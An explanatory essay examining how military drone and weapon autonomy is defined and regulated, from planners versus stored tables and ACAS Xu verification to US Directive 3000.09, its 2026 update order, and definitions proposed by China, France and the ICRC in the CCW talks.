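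Despite this result, some drones may not need a planner. Jonsson and Backstrom showed that a small, fast and complete method exists when software can find shortest plans quickly. The reconnaissance drone's formula is an example of a small method, since one line of arithmetic replaces a huge table of routes and radars. Size alone therefore cannot distinguish a stored response from one the drone works out.

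Authorship also cannot distinguish a preset response from a course of action the drone works out. Each ACAS Xu table covers nearly 90 million situations, and an optimisation program, not a person, calculated the responses. The program did this earlier, on the ground, and the aircraft only looks up the stored response.

For a commander, a table and a planner differ mostly in degree, depending on what people can foresee and review. If the table is short, she can read what the drone will do when it meets a radar and change the entry before take-off. If the drone has a planner, she can examine the formula and try some sample cases, but the 42 km detour does not exist until the software generates it. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* also treats automation and autonomy as two ends of a continuous scale.

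A planner differs in kind from a table of preset responses, even if nobody watching the drone could tell them apart. During the flight, the planner generates at least two courses of action, compares them with a goal and rejects one. A billion-row table that gave identical answers would do none of this. "Choose" can therefore refer to the planner's process without implying that the planner understands anything. To make the drone more cautious, staff can change one weight in the planner, whereas they would have to find and rewrite every affected row in the table.

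### Surprise is not the same as choice

A preset response can surprise a drone's operator, and an operator can predict a course of action that the drone works out itself. Predictability is therefore not a reliable way to tell the two apart, even though definitions such as NATO's mention unpredictability.

The planner described above is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Suppose w is 50 and the operator also estimates the probability of detection on the direct route at 0.4, and therefore expects the drone to take the detour. The drone's map shows a ridge that hides part of the direct route, so the drone estimates the probability at 0.28. With that estimate, the direct route scores 44 and the detour 44.5, so the drone takes the direct route. This surprises the operator, even though the software contains no randomness.

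A planner can also be completely predictable. At w = 200 the direct route scores 110 and the detour 52, so anyone who knew the formula and had rough estimates would expect it to choose the detour, even though the software still generates and compares the routes. A drone that picks one of two stored routes by a random number is unpredictable, but it has not evaluated them against any goal. Staff might want this on a regular patrol so that an enemy cannot learn the schedule.

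A trained neural network is usually deterministic too, but a small change in a reading can change its output in a way nobody expects.

Even preset responses can be hard to predict when several apply at once. PX4's developers provide a simulator in which owners can test what the drone will do when different triggers occur. An owner who set every action may still need the simulator to find out how the actions combine.

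A commander needs to know both whether the drone will generate its own course of action and how accurately the commander's staff can forecast the result. The commander may accept a drone with a planner if it stays within a small area where staff have tested it, but reject one with only stored responses if nobody has checked what happens when three of those responses conflict.

### Testing planners and learned policies

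*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), written for the US Navy's research office, lists 565 questions about risk for commanders to consider before handing decisions to a machine. One group asks whether tests represent the depth, breadth and complexity of the place where the machine will operate, and another asks whether the length and area of a mission could invalidate the earlier risk assessment. Both matter for planning software because a longer flight over a larger area will expose it to more situations that nobody tested.

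Tests of the reconnaissance drone's planner are most useful near the points where its choice changes. With w at 50, it switches routes when the estimated probability of detection on the direct route crosses 0.29. If every test used a probability of 0.4, the planner would always choose the detour, and the testers might never see the drone fly past a radar. They would also have to test the estimate, since the planner can compare routes correctly and still choose a bad one if the estimate is wrong.

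Checking each plan separately is not enough either. Jonsson and Backstrom describe a planner that software calls again after every step. Each plan is valid, but its first step undoes the previous step, so the machine never reaches its goal. A drone could similarly turn towards a detour, recalculate, and turn back. In their example, a planner that always found the shortest plan would avoid the problem.

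For learned policies, ACAS Xu provides better evidence. In the 2018 simulations, the networks had seemed able to replace the tables without loss of performance. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for the worst cases instead. They started from near collisions, defined as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They then worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier positions from which the networks' advice would have led to the near collision. If they got back to a point where the aircraft were more than about 18.5 km apart, they had found a complete path to a near collision.

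To make the search manageable, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They made the grid finer until they found cases in which the original system, without rounding, also allowed a collision. Their assumptions favoured the networks. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed advice immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. When they placed tighter limits on the drone's speed, they could prove the rounded version safe. The collisions do not prove that learning caused the problem, because Bak and Tran tested an early prototype and some of the failures may have come from the tables that the networks copied.

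*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables entry by entry. The networks matched 92 to 99 per cent of the entries for no turn, but only 57 to 70 per cent of the entries for a turn. An average over all situations would mostly reflect the easy no-turn cases. However, the comparison may exaggerate the danger, because it counts a weak left turn in place of a strong one as a mismatch, just like a turn in the wrong direction. The paper is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

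Boniol and colleagues then exactly reproduced the tables' advice in decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns only once. The diagrams took up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, compared with 944 megabytes for the original. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the scores behind each piece of advice, which limits the diagrams to handling one other aircraft at a time. Still, the diagrams support Chapman's point that a large table for a real task may contain a lot of repetition.

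The diagrams allowed a computer to check statements about every stored situation at once. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that earlier researchers had expected the system to have and, in some cases, had verified on a few of the networks. Four failed in at least one of the five tables. For each failure, the software produced a counterexample, which the team confirmed in the original data. They left open whether the tables or the expectations were wrong.

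Stored responses can also be hard for people to review. In principle anyone could have looked up the unexpected entries, but nobody can read 90 million rows, and the diagrams themselves produce about 1.5 million lines of computer code. Review was possible because people could use a program to answer a precise question about all the rows. Engineers may sometimes be able to check a planner or a network in the same way, although they still have to think of the right questions, and the number of possible inputs is usually much larger.

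### Measuring autonomy from behaviour

These tests require access to the software. An armed force that meets an unfamiliar drone has only the data from its own sensors. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposes a measure for this situation, partly so that defenders can recognise an autonomous system and respond to it.

Pittman's method starts with a table of actions, such as turning left or right, that people perform when they do the same job. An observer records the drone's actions and looks each one up in the table. If both records contain the same set of actions, software calculates the edit distance between them, which is the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. A larger distance suggests more autonomy.

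Suppose human pilots usually pass a radar by flying straight, left, straight, right and straight. If the drone flies straight, right, straight, left and straight, two of its five actions differ, so the edit distance is 2 in the simplest version of the calculation. Pittman converts this distance into a score from 0 to 5.9, though the paper does not explain how, and assigns the score to one of five levels. Each level is a minimum, because a drone may have abilities it did not use while someone was watching.

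Pittman proposed a formula and outlined an algorithm but tested neither on a real or simulated drone, so there are no results on accuracy. He acknowledged that the method needs good sensor data, that biased or deliberately misleading observations could distort it, and that it covers only actions with a recorded human equivalent. The last limit is awkward for a measure of autonomy because the algorithm discards any manoeuvre that no person has performed, and those may be the new manoeuvres that a planner or a learned policy is most likely to produce.

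A more basic difficulty is that different designs can produce the same flight and so receive the same score. The reconnaissance drone might take the detour because staff stored it under "divert", because a planner scored it at 44.5, or because a network had learned to turn left. A drone with a faulty compass might score higher than any of these three, and a remotely piloted drone would score well if its pilot had unusual habits.

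Pittman's review of earlier measures includes a 2021 attempt by Meakin to quantify initiative. The measure subtracts the number of times a supervisor intervened from the number of changes in the drone's surroundings, then divides the result by the number of changes. With 20 changes and 5 interventions, the score is 0.75. This comes close to measuring system initiative in its plain sense, but it does not measure planning. A drone that met every change with a preset response would get the maximum score if its supervisor never intervened.

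Other researchers have assessed what weapons can do from published information rather than from their behaviour. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes a database in which Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, recorded about 20 capabilities for each of 284 weapon systems. Roff grouped the capabilities into moving, identifying targets, and a third category that included setting goals and planning. Most "smart" weapons rated highly on the first two, but few if any had the third. The survey is ten years old, and its public sources may omit or exaggerate a system's abilities. However, it records planning separately from moving without a pilot, which Pittman's score and Meakin's fraction cannot do.

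A tester who has the drone can learn more by changing one thing at a time. In a simulator, the tester could make the detour a kilometre longer on each run, note when the drone stops taking it, then repeat the runs with a weaker radar. With the planner at w = 50, the drone would accept a detour of just under 47.5 km around the original radar, but only about 37.5 km if the probability of detection on the direct route fell to 0.2. A drone using a short table with an entry for "radar ahead" would not make this trade-off. An observer who sees an unfamiliar drone pass a radar once cannot run this test.

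## The American directive: selecting and engaging targets, 2012 to 2026

In 2012, the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, a weapons policy that did not use levels of autonomy. The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon such levels the same year. The four-level scale of 2011 had graded a drone by how much it could do without a person. The directive instead classifies a weapon by who selects its targets and who engages them, meaning who uses force against them. The drone's route to its target and the sophistication of its software do not affect the classification.

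The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers only armed systems and excludes mines, cyber tools, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. An unarmed reconnaissance drone is outside the directive even if it plans its whole flight. Adding a missile would bring the drone under the directive, even if its planning software stayed the same.

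### Supervised weapons are autonomous weapons

The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A person still limits where and for how long it may fight, but nobody has to decide on each target.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else by itself. The department's list includes finding and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the selected targets, deciding when to fire and homing in on them.

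An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets its operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The department defined it as a kind of autonomous weapon, rather than a stage between semi-autonomous and autonomous, because it selects its target and starts its attack without waiting for an operator's approval. In the terms of the older scales, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it operates under management by consent for each target, and autonomous if it operates under management by exception.

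Suppose an army has three armed drones:

- The radar striker receives the position of one radar station, which an operator picked out on a satellite picture. The drone compares several routes, flies the best one, works out a new one when it detects a missile battery, and decides from which direction to attack.
- The road patroller flies up and down a road along a stored path. When its software recognises a missile launcher, it alerts its operator and attacks ten seconds later unless the operator cancels.
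- The tank hunter searches a square of desert ten kilometres across with its radio off. It flies in stored parallel lines and attacks anything its software recognises as a tank.

| | Radar striker | Road patroller | Tank hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | The operator | The software | The software |
| Who works out the route | The drone's planner, in flight | Staff, before take-off | Staff, before take-off |
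| Whether a person can stop the attack | Only if the link works | Yes, for ten seconds | No |
| Category in the directive | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |

Only the radar striker works out its own course of action, yet it is the only one of the three drones that is not an autonomous weapon under the directive. The tank hunter follows a stored path and applies one fixed rule, so it would probably have counted as automated under British doctrine, but it is autonomous in the directive's fullest sense.

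A drone can also count as "semi-autonomous" when nobody is monitoring it. If the radar striker loses its link halfway, no one can recall it, whereas the operator of the road patroller can still cancel an attack. All three drones show system initiative, but the directive's glossary has no entry for that term or for "course of action".

### One dimension out of three

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he separates three dimensions of autonomy that people often confuse. The first is the task the machine performs. The second is the relationship between the person and the machine during that task, in which the machine may wait for the person, act under supervision or act alone. The third is the sophistication of the machine's decision-making, which ranges from a simple trigger to software that pursues a goal in ways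 its user may not foresee.

A machine can change on one dimension without changing on the others. Better planning software would make the radar striker more sophisticated without changing its task or its relationship to the operator. Removing the operator's cancel button from the road patroller would change its relationship to people without making its software more sophisticated.

The directive's definitions depend on the task, which is always selecting and engaging targets, and on the system's relationship to the operator, not on how sophisticated the system is. Gregory Allen made this point in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He noted that the definitions never mention machine learning, because traditional software is enough for some autonomous weapons.

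Allen's example was the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that its manufacturer calls autonomous. It circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives at a radar that matches. This is close to a preset response, since people chose both the trigger and the action before launch. The Harpy is still an autonomous weapon because no person picks which radar it hits.

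A weapon can also have sophisticated navigation without changing category. In 2020 a Pentagon official said he wanted future hypersonic missiles to use AI to "optimize flight characteristics". CSIS's Allen called that kind of autonomy irrelevant to the directive, but warned that loose talk about it could alarm other nuclear powers.

### What counts as selecting

The directive's 2023 glossary defines "target selection" as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", so critics who complain that the directive leaves "select" undefined are only partly right. However, a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify "potential targets", which means the distinction between identifying and selecting a target depends entirely on the words "for engagement". The software in such a weapon may classify an object, but a person must decide that it is a target to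 attack.

Software can leave the operator little to decide. Suppose a drone marks thirty vehicles as possible launchers and ranks them, and the operator clicks on the first after two seconds. The operator has formally selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive's definition, regardless of how much the operator knew. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position.

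Until 2023, "specific target group" was also undefined. The new glossary describes it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or type of target, such as one model of tank. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, a line-by-line commentary on the new text, considers this the text's most significant clarification. Without it, a manufacturer could have argued that "all T-72 tanks in this valley" was a group an operator had selected, and that the tank hunter was therefore semi-autonomous.

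The definition does not settle how long a set of targets counts as a group. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for them one by one.

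If the tanks can drive at 30 km/h, each could be up to 10 km away after twenty minutes, so the drones would have to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so after forty minutes it would be about 1,260 square kilometres. Other tanks, perhaps including friendly ones, may well be inside the circle. A drone that attacks any tank it finds there is behaving like the tank hunter, even though its operator selected a specific group.

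A weapon's category can also depend on how crews use it. Some missiles switch on their seekers only near the end of the flight and home in on what they find. The department treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected target. Crews can meet that condition when they fire at a lone warship in open water, but the claim that a person selected the target is much weaker when they fire into a crowded strait.

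The American defence company Anduril sells a drone called Altius that illustrates the same point. According to Just Security, the drone can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. By his account, then, a drone that could be an autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one, and an inspector might not be able to tell which it was by taking it apart.

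The directive's autonomous category includes ship and base defences in their automatic modes, even while a crew watches them. The directive also covers non-lethal force, so a drone that selects enemy radars by itself and jams them is an autonomous weapon system under the definition.

### When the radio link fails

Jamming can cut off a supervised drone from its supervisor, or a semi-autonomous drone from the person who selects its targets. In 2012 the Department of Defense addressed the second case by requiring engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected.

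Under the rule, if the radar striker lost its link, it could fly on and destroy the radar station instead of returning to base, because an operator had chosen that target. If the station had driven away, the drone could not choose a fuel truck in its place.

The 2023 version omits that sentence but keeps much of its effect. A drone that picked its own targets whenever it lost contact would have an autonomous mode, and the department says that a weapon with such a mode no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous for review purposes. The rewriting did remove a design requirement that testers could check by jamming a drone on a range. The surviving definition depends on what a weapon "is intended" to do.

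The road patroller is a harder case because the old rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons. If an enemy jams the drone's link, the ten-second countdown still runs, but the operator cannot cancel it. The drone then behaves like the tank hunter unless its designers made it hold fire.

Under the 2023 glossary, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement even after a system failure, and the definition of "failure" includes degraded communications. Together, these entries suggest that a drone that keeps attacking while jammed is not "operator-supervised". The department could have stated this directly, as it did for semi-autonomous weapons in 2012.

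### The directive does not ban autonomous weapons

Many people, including some senior officers, believe that American policy requires a person to approve every lethal attack. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked at the Pentagon on defences against drones, said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something similar about lethal force against people.

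Allen, of CSIS, replied that Pelini was "simply wrong". The directive contained no such requirement, and the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Allen thought the mistake had practical consequences, because an officer who thinks a weapon is illegal will not ask engineers to build it, and Pelini's own field included defensive weapons that the directive expressly exempted from its special review.

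Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and instead sets requirements, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never defined "appropriate". In a 2016 statement at the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the United States explained that it had left the term vague deliberately, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. A person may exercise this judgement well before the attack. For example, a commander might send the tank hunter into a desert only after staff confirm that no civilians or friendly forces are there.

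The directive's one firm limit is that a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match what its commander intended, and otherwise stop or request an operator's input before continuing. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no bounds in time or geography. The directive sets no maximum for either, so a long mission over a large area could in principle comply.

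### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The main obstacle for a new autonomous weapon is two reviews, each by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The first takes place before formal development, when a programme moves from early design to building the real product. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. For the second review, before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

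At the first review, the officials look mostly at designs and plans. They check that the weapon allows for human judgement, that its way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and objects other than the target, and that the programme has a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have shown how the weapon performs against an enemy who tries to defeat it, operators must have suitable training, and engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

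Four kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as the radar striker
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, such as a gun that shoots down incoming rockets
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

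The last three may target only materiel, the military word for equipment, but such attacks can still kill people. Scharre lists aircraft among the permitted targets of the defensive weapons, and an aircraft may have a crew, as did both aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

Supervision alone does not exempt a weapon from the senior review. The road patroller has a supervisor, but it hunts for launchers rather than defending anything, so it needs the review, as does the tank hunter. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing, a legal review and the normal purchasing process.

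An approved weapon that is later changed needs a second approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from the original ones that the old approval no longer covers them. This partly answers CSIS's Allen, who had asked the year before whether engineers would have to repeat the process every time they retrained a machine learning model. Retraining that only keeps recognition accurate would presumably not need another review, but the department did not say how to measure a substantial difference.

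The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Scharre describes the waiver as an escape clause from the approval process. It lifts only the sections on senior approval, so the weapon must still be tested, undergo legal review and allow for human judgement.

It is unclear how often officials use any of these procedures. In 2022, ten years after the directive appeared, CSIS's Allen reported that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the senior review. After the revision, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had been or would be subject to the review. In 2026, Just Security wrote that it knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but noted that the department had never directly denied it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials have blocked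 weapons, approved them in secret or had few to review.

### What changed in 2023

The core definitions survived the revision, apart from the replacement of "human operator" with "operator". The glossary states that an operator is a person, so the change does not let one machine supervise another. The more important changes concerned limits, exemptions and procedure:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
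| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vehicles on the spot | Also weapons some distance away, and those that protect uncrewed vehicles |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or type |
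| Semi-autonomous weapons with a lost link | Explicit rule against choosing new targets | No separate rule |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

The wider exemption removed a practical safeguard. Under the old rule, people had to be in the same place as a supervised defensive weapon, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now they may be far away and depend on a network. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is looser still. Scharre points out that it omits the requirement that the weapon be for local defence against sudden or massed attacks.

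Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the department had not radically altered its policy, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2023) thought the new version seemed designed to help bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal.

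The text partly supports each reading. The limit on area and the definition of a target group make it harder to pass off the tank hunter as a less autonomous weapon, while the exemptions and the waiver make other weapons easier to field. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive had required a review without explaining how to start one. The revised directive names an office to receive requests, creates a working group to advise programmes, and includes a flow chart. A clear procedure helps officials catch weapons that need scrutiny and helps sponsors get their weapons approved.

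### Anthropic and "fully autonomous weapons"

Few non-specialists argued about these definitions until 2026. In February of that year, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, partly over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance and was blacklisted as a "supply chain risk".

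The two common descriptions of Anthropic's refusal, "autonomous weapons" and "fully autonomous weapons", could mean different things. The directive defines no category called "fully autonomous". The phrase could cover every weapon that can select and engage targets without further input, including a supervised gun that shoots down rockets, or only weapons that nobody can stop, which would exclude the road patroller. Software that ranks targets for a person to choose from would fall outside both meanings. A company and a government that put the phrase in a contract would have to define it there.

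### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The department must then review the directive every year, whereas the first revision came more than ten years after the directive was issued.

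The White House did not specify the new definitions, but it wanted the directive to respect the chain of command and match the memorandum's wider aims, which can conflict. One aim is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another is to ensure that all AI systems are controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". The tank hunter flies with its radio off, so nobody can monitor or correct it before it returns. A strict reading of "controllable" would rule it out, although the 2023 directive does not. Under a looser reading, it would be enough for people to be able to correct its software after the flight.

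The memorandum also instructs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web connected this clause with the Anthropic dispute, since it would prevent a supplier from withdrawing a model over how the military used it.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to question the speed of the update. He feared that shorter testing or weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including whether allies receive briefings when autonomous weapons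 pass through their territory. His argument concerns the timetable and the memorandum's stated aims, and its strength depends on what the department eventually changes.

### Should the definition cover targeting software?

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the memorandum, proposed a larger change. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argued that people still apply the directive to the object that delivers the force, such as a drone, even though the important decision may come from software that commands many drones at once. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that directs one.

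Suppose such a program receives video from forty drones, recognises a missile launcher, and sends its coordinates to the nearest armed drone, which flies there and attacks. No person takes part. A manufacturer might say that the armed drone is semi-autonomous, because the program found the launcher, and that the program is not a weapon.

The existing text already answers this fairly well. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, and an operator has to be a person. Since a program selected the launcher, the drone does not qualify as semi-autonomous. However, the directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so an official could still try to keep the program itself out of the review. Bondar and Mande's wording would remove that doubt.

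They also suggested that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This is much broader than their own definition, and could include a program that only recommends targets to a person, or perhaps one that chooses which drones to refuel before a strike. If the senior review covered all of these, three officials would spend much of their time on software that selects no targets. The narrower definition deals with the forty drones without this extra work.

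In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande urge the United States to begin experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises because, they argue, Russia is already learning from combat. They want the software included so that it comes under the same testing and accountability as the weapons it commands.

A Just Security article argued for a smaller update that would keep the three existing definitions and clarify how they apply. It said the department should state how tightly an operator must define a specific target group, so that a commander knows whether the swarm may pursue scattered tanks, and should explain where newer kinds of planning software fit. Scale AI, an American company, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and offer commanders possible courses of action.

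A drone or program that proposes a course of action for approval seems to fit the directive's semi-autonomous category, which requires an operator to select individual targets or specific groups of targets. But the directive does not specify how many targets a single approval can cover. Suppose a program presents a plan with forty targets, and a commander who has studied three of them accepts the whole plan. If that counts as selecting all forty, software could in effect choose most of the targets in a war while every weapon involved remained semi-autonomous.

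The smaller update looks more achievable in 90 days because it would leave the existing categories and approvals intact. But the Just Security article does not specify how strict the limit on a target group should be. For the scattered tanks, a useful rule would probably need a maximum time since a person last saw the group, a maximum search area, or both. Since five minutes may be too long over a town but too short at sea, the department could set these limits separately for each weapon.

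### The position in December 2026

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The department appears not to have published an updated directive by 4 December, so the 2023 version remained the latest published policy. The department may have finished a draft or issued guidance in secret. The memorandum separately required a classified annex but did not call for the new directive itself to be secret, and the department had cleared the 2023 version for public release.

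Meanwhile the Pentagon has been reorganising its drone forces. On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027. The milestones in the article include new career fields for robotics and talks with Congress about the command's powers, but not a revision of Directive 3000.09.

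"Autonomous" has a looser meaning in the command's name than in the directive. According to the memo Vincent obtained, the command's mission is to lead the department in "autonomous warfare" by building and sustaining large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities". Many such drones have a pilot who steers them by radio and picks every target. Under the directive, these drones would be semi-autonomous at most, and it would not cover unarmed ones.

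## What states have called full autonomy in the Geneva talks, 2014 to 2026

The American directive binds only the Pentagon, and an international rule would need wording that rival armed forces can all accept. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The 128 parties decide by consensus, and for most of that time they had no agreed definition of these weapons.

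During the talks, governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed their own definitions. Two weapons show how much these definitions differ. One is a Phalanx gun on a warship, set to fire at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can switch it off. The other is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles for hours and dives at a radar whose signal matches one in its stored library. We assume here that nobody can recall the Harpy after launch.

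### China's five characteristics

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) separates unacceptable systems, which states would prohibit, from acceptable ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable system has these characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
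- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario and the target.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities further than people expected.

China had proposed the same five characteristics in 2018, in a definition that *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, called "somewhat narrow". The ban that China suggested in 2022 covers only systems with all five, which is one of the 32 possible combinations of having or lacking each characteristic. China left the list open, but if a weapon must have everything on it, adding a sixth characteristic would make the ban narrower.

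The Phalanx is lethal, but a sailor can switch it off, it fires only at objects that move like a threat, and it does not learn. The Harpy comes closer, with at most three of the five characteristics. Nobody intervenes after launch and nobody can stop it, but it attacks only radars that match its library, and it cannot add to the library.

No armed force seems likely to want a weapon with all five. Read literally, "indiscriminate killing" describes a machine that would attack its owner's troops as readily as the enemy's, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A weapon whose software can tell a tank from a bus would fall outside the category. The condition on evolution also excludes any neural network that engineers train beforehand and then leave unchanged.

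China's categories of acceptable and unacceptable systems do not cover every weapon. Acceptable systems are always under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. The Phalanx meets this definition, but the Harpy fits neither category.

China was much less concerned about autonomy outside what it called the killing chain. It said that reconnaissance drones, for example, could be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns. Such a drone's status would therefore be the same even if a planner worked out its entire course of action.

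### France's line between full and partial autonomy

In 2021 the chair of the expert talks, inspired by a French and German proposal, suggested separating fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. France returned to the idea in a 2022 paper with Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the paper among that year's working papers.

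The seven states wanted to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" (United Nations, 2022). They would regulate all other lethal weapons with autonomous features. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, people would have to remain responsible, exercise appropriate control and take measures to reduce the risks.

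A weapon that a person can stop is not completely outside human control, so the Phalanx would be only partially autonomous. Nobody controls the Harpy after launch, but an officer decides to launch it, and staff choose the area and load the library. If those decisions count as control, the Harpy is partially autonomous too. A weapon that went into action without anyone's decision would clearly be fully autonomous, but no armed force has admitted to having one.

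This prohibition could apply whether or not the weapon can change its own rules. It would cover a machine with fixed rules if nobody commanded it. It might also cover a machine that rewrote its own list of targets, even if an officer had launched it, because the machine would no longer be carrying out the officer's order. The French and Chinese approaches would probably both leave the Harpy legal, but under the French approach it would have to meet the conditions for partially autonomous weapons.

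### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then trigger the attack. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

Both the Phalanx and the Harpy meet this definition. The Phalanx qualifies even though a sailor can switch it off, because it selects targets and fires without waiting for him. A preset response is enough, so the weapon does not have to learn or plan. The American definition of 2012 is much the same.

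| | China: unacceptable system | France and partners: fully autonomous system | ICRC: autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person still stop it? | No | No | Possibly |
| Must it change its own rules? | It must learn and expand its abilities | No | No |
| Phalanx with a sailor watching | Outside, and acceptable | Outside, but regulated | Inside |
| Harpy that nobody can recall | Outside, but not acceptable either | Probably outside, but regulated | Inside |
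| Existing weapons inside | Almost certainly none | None that any state admits to | Many |

None of the three requires a weapon to choose its own goals.

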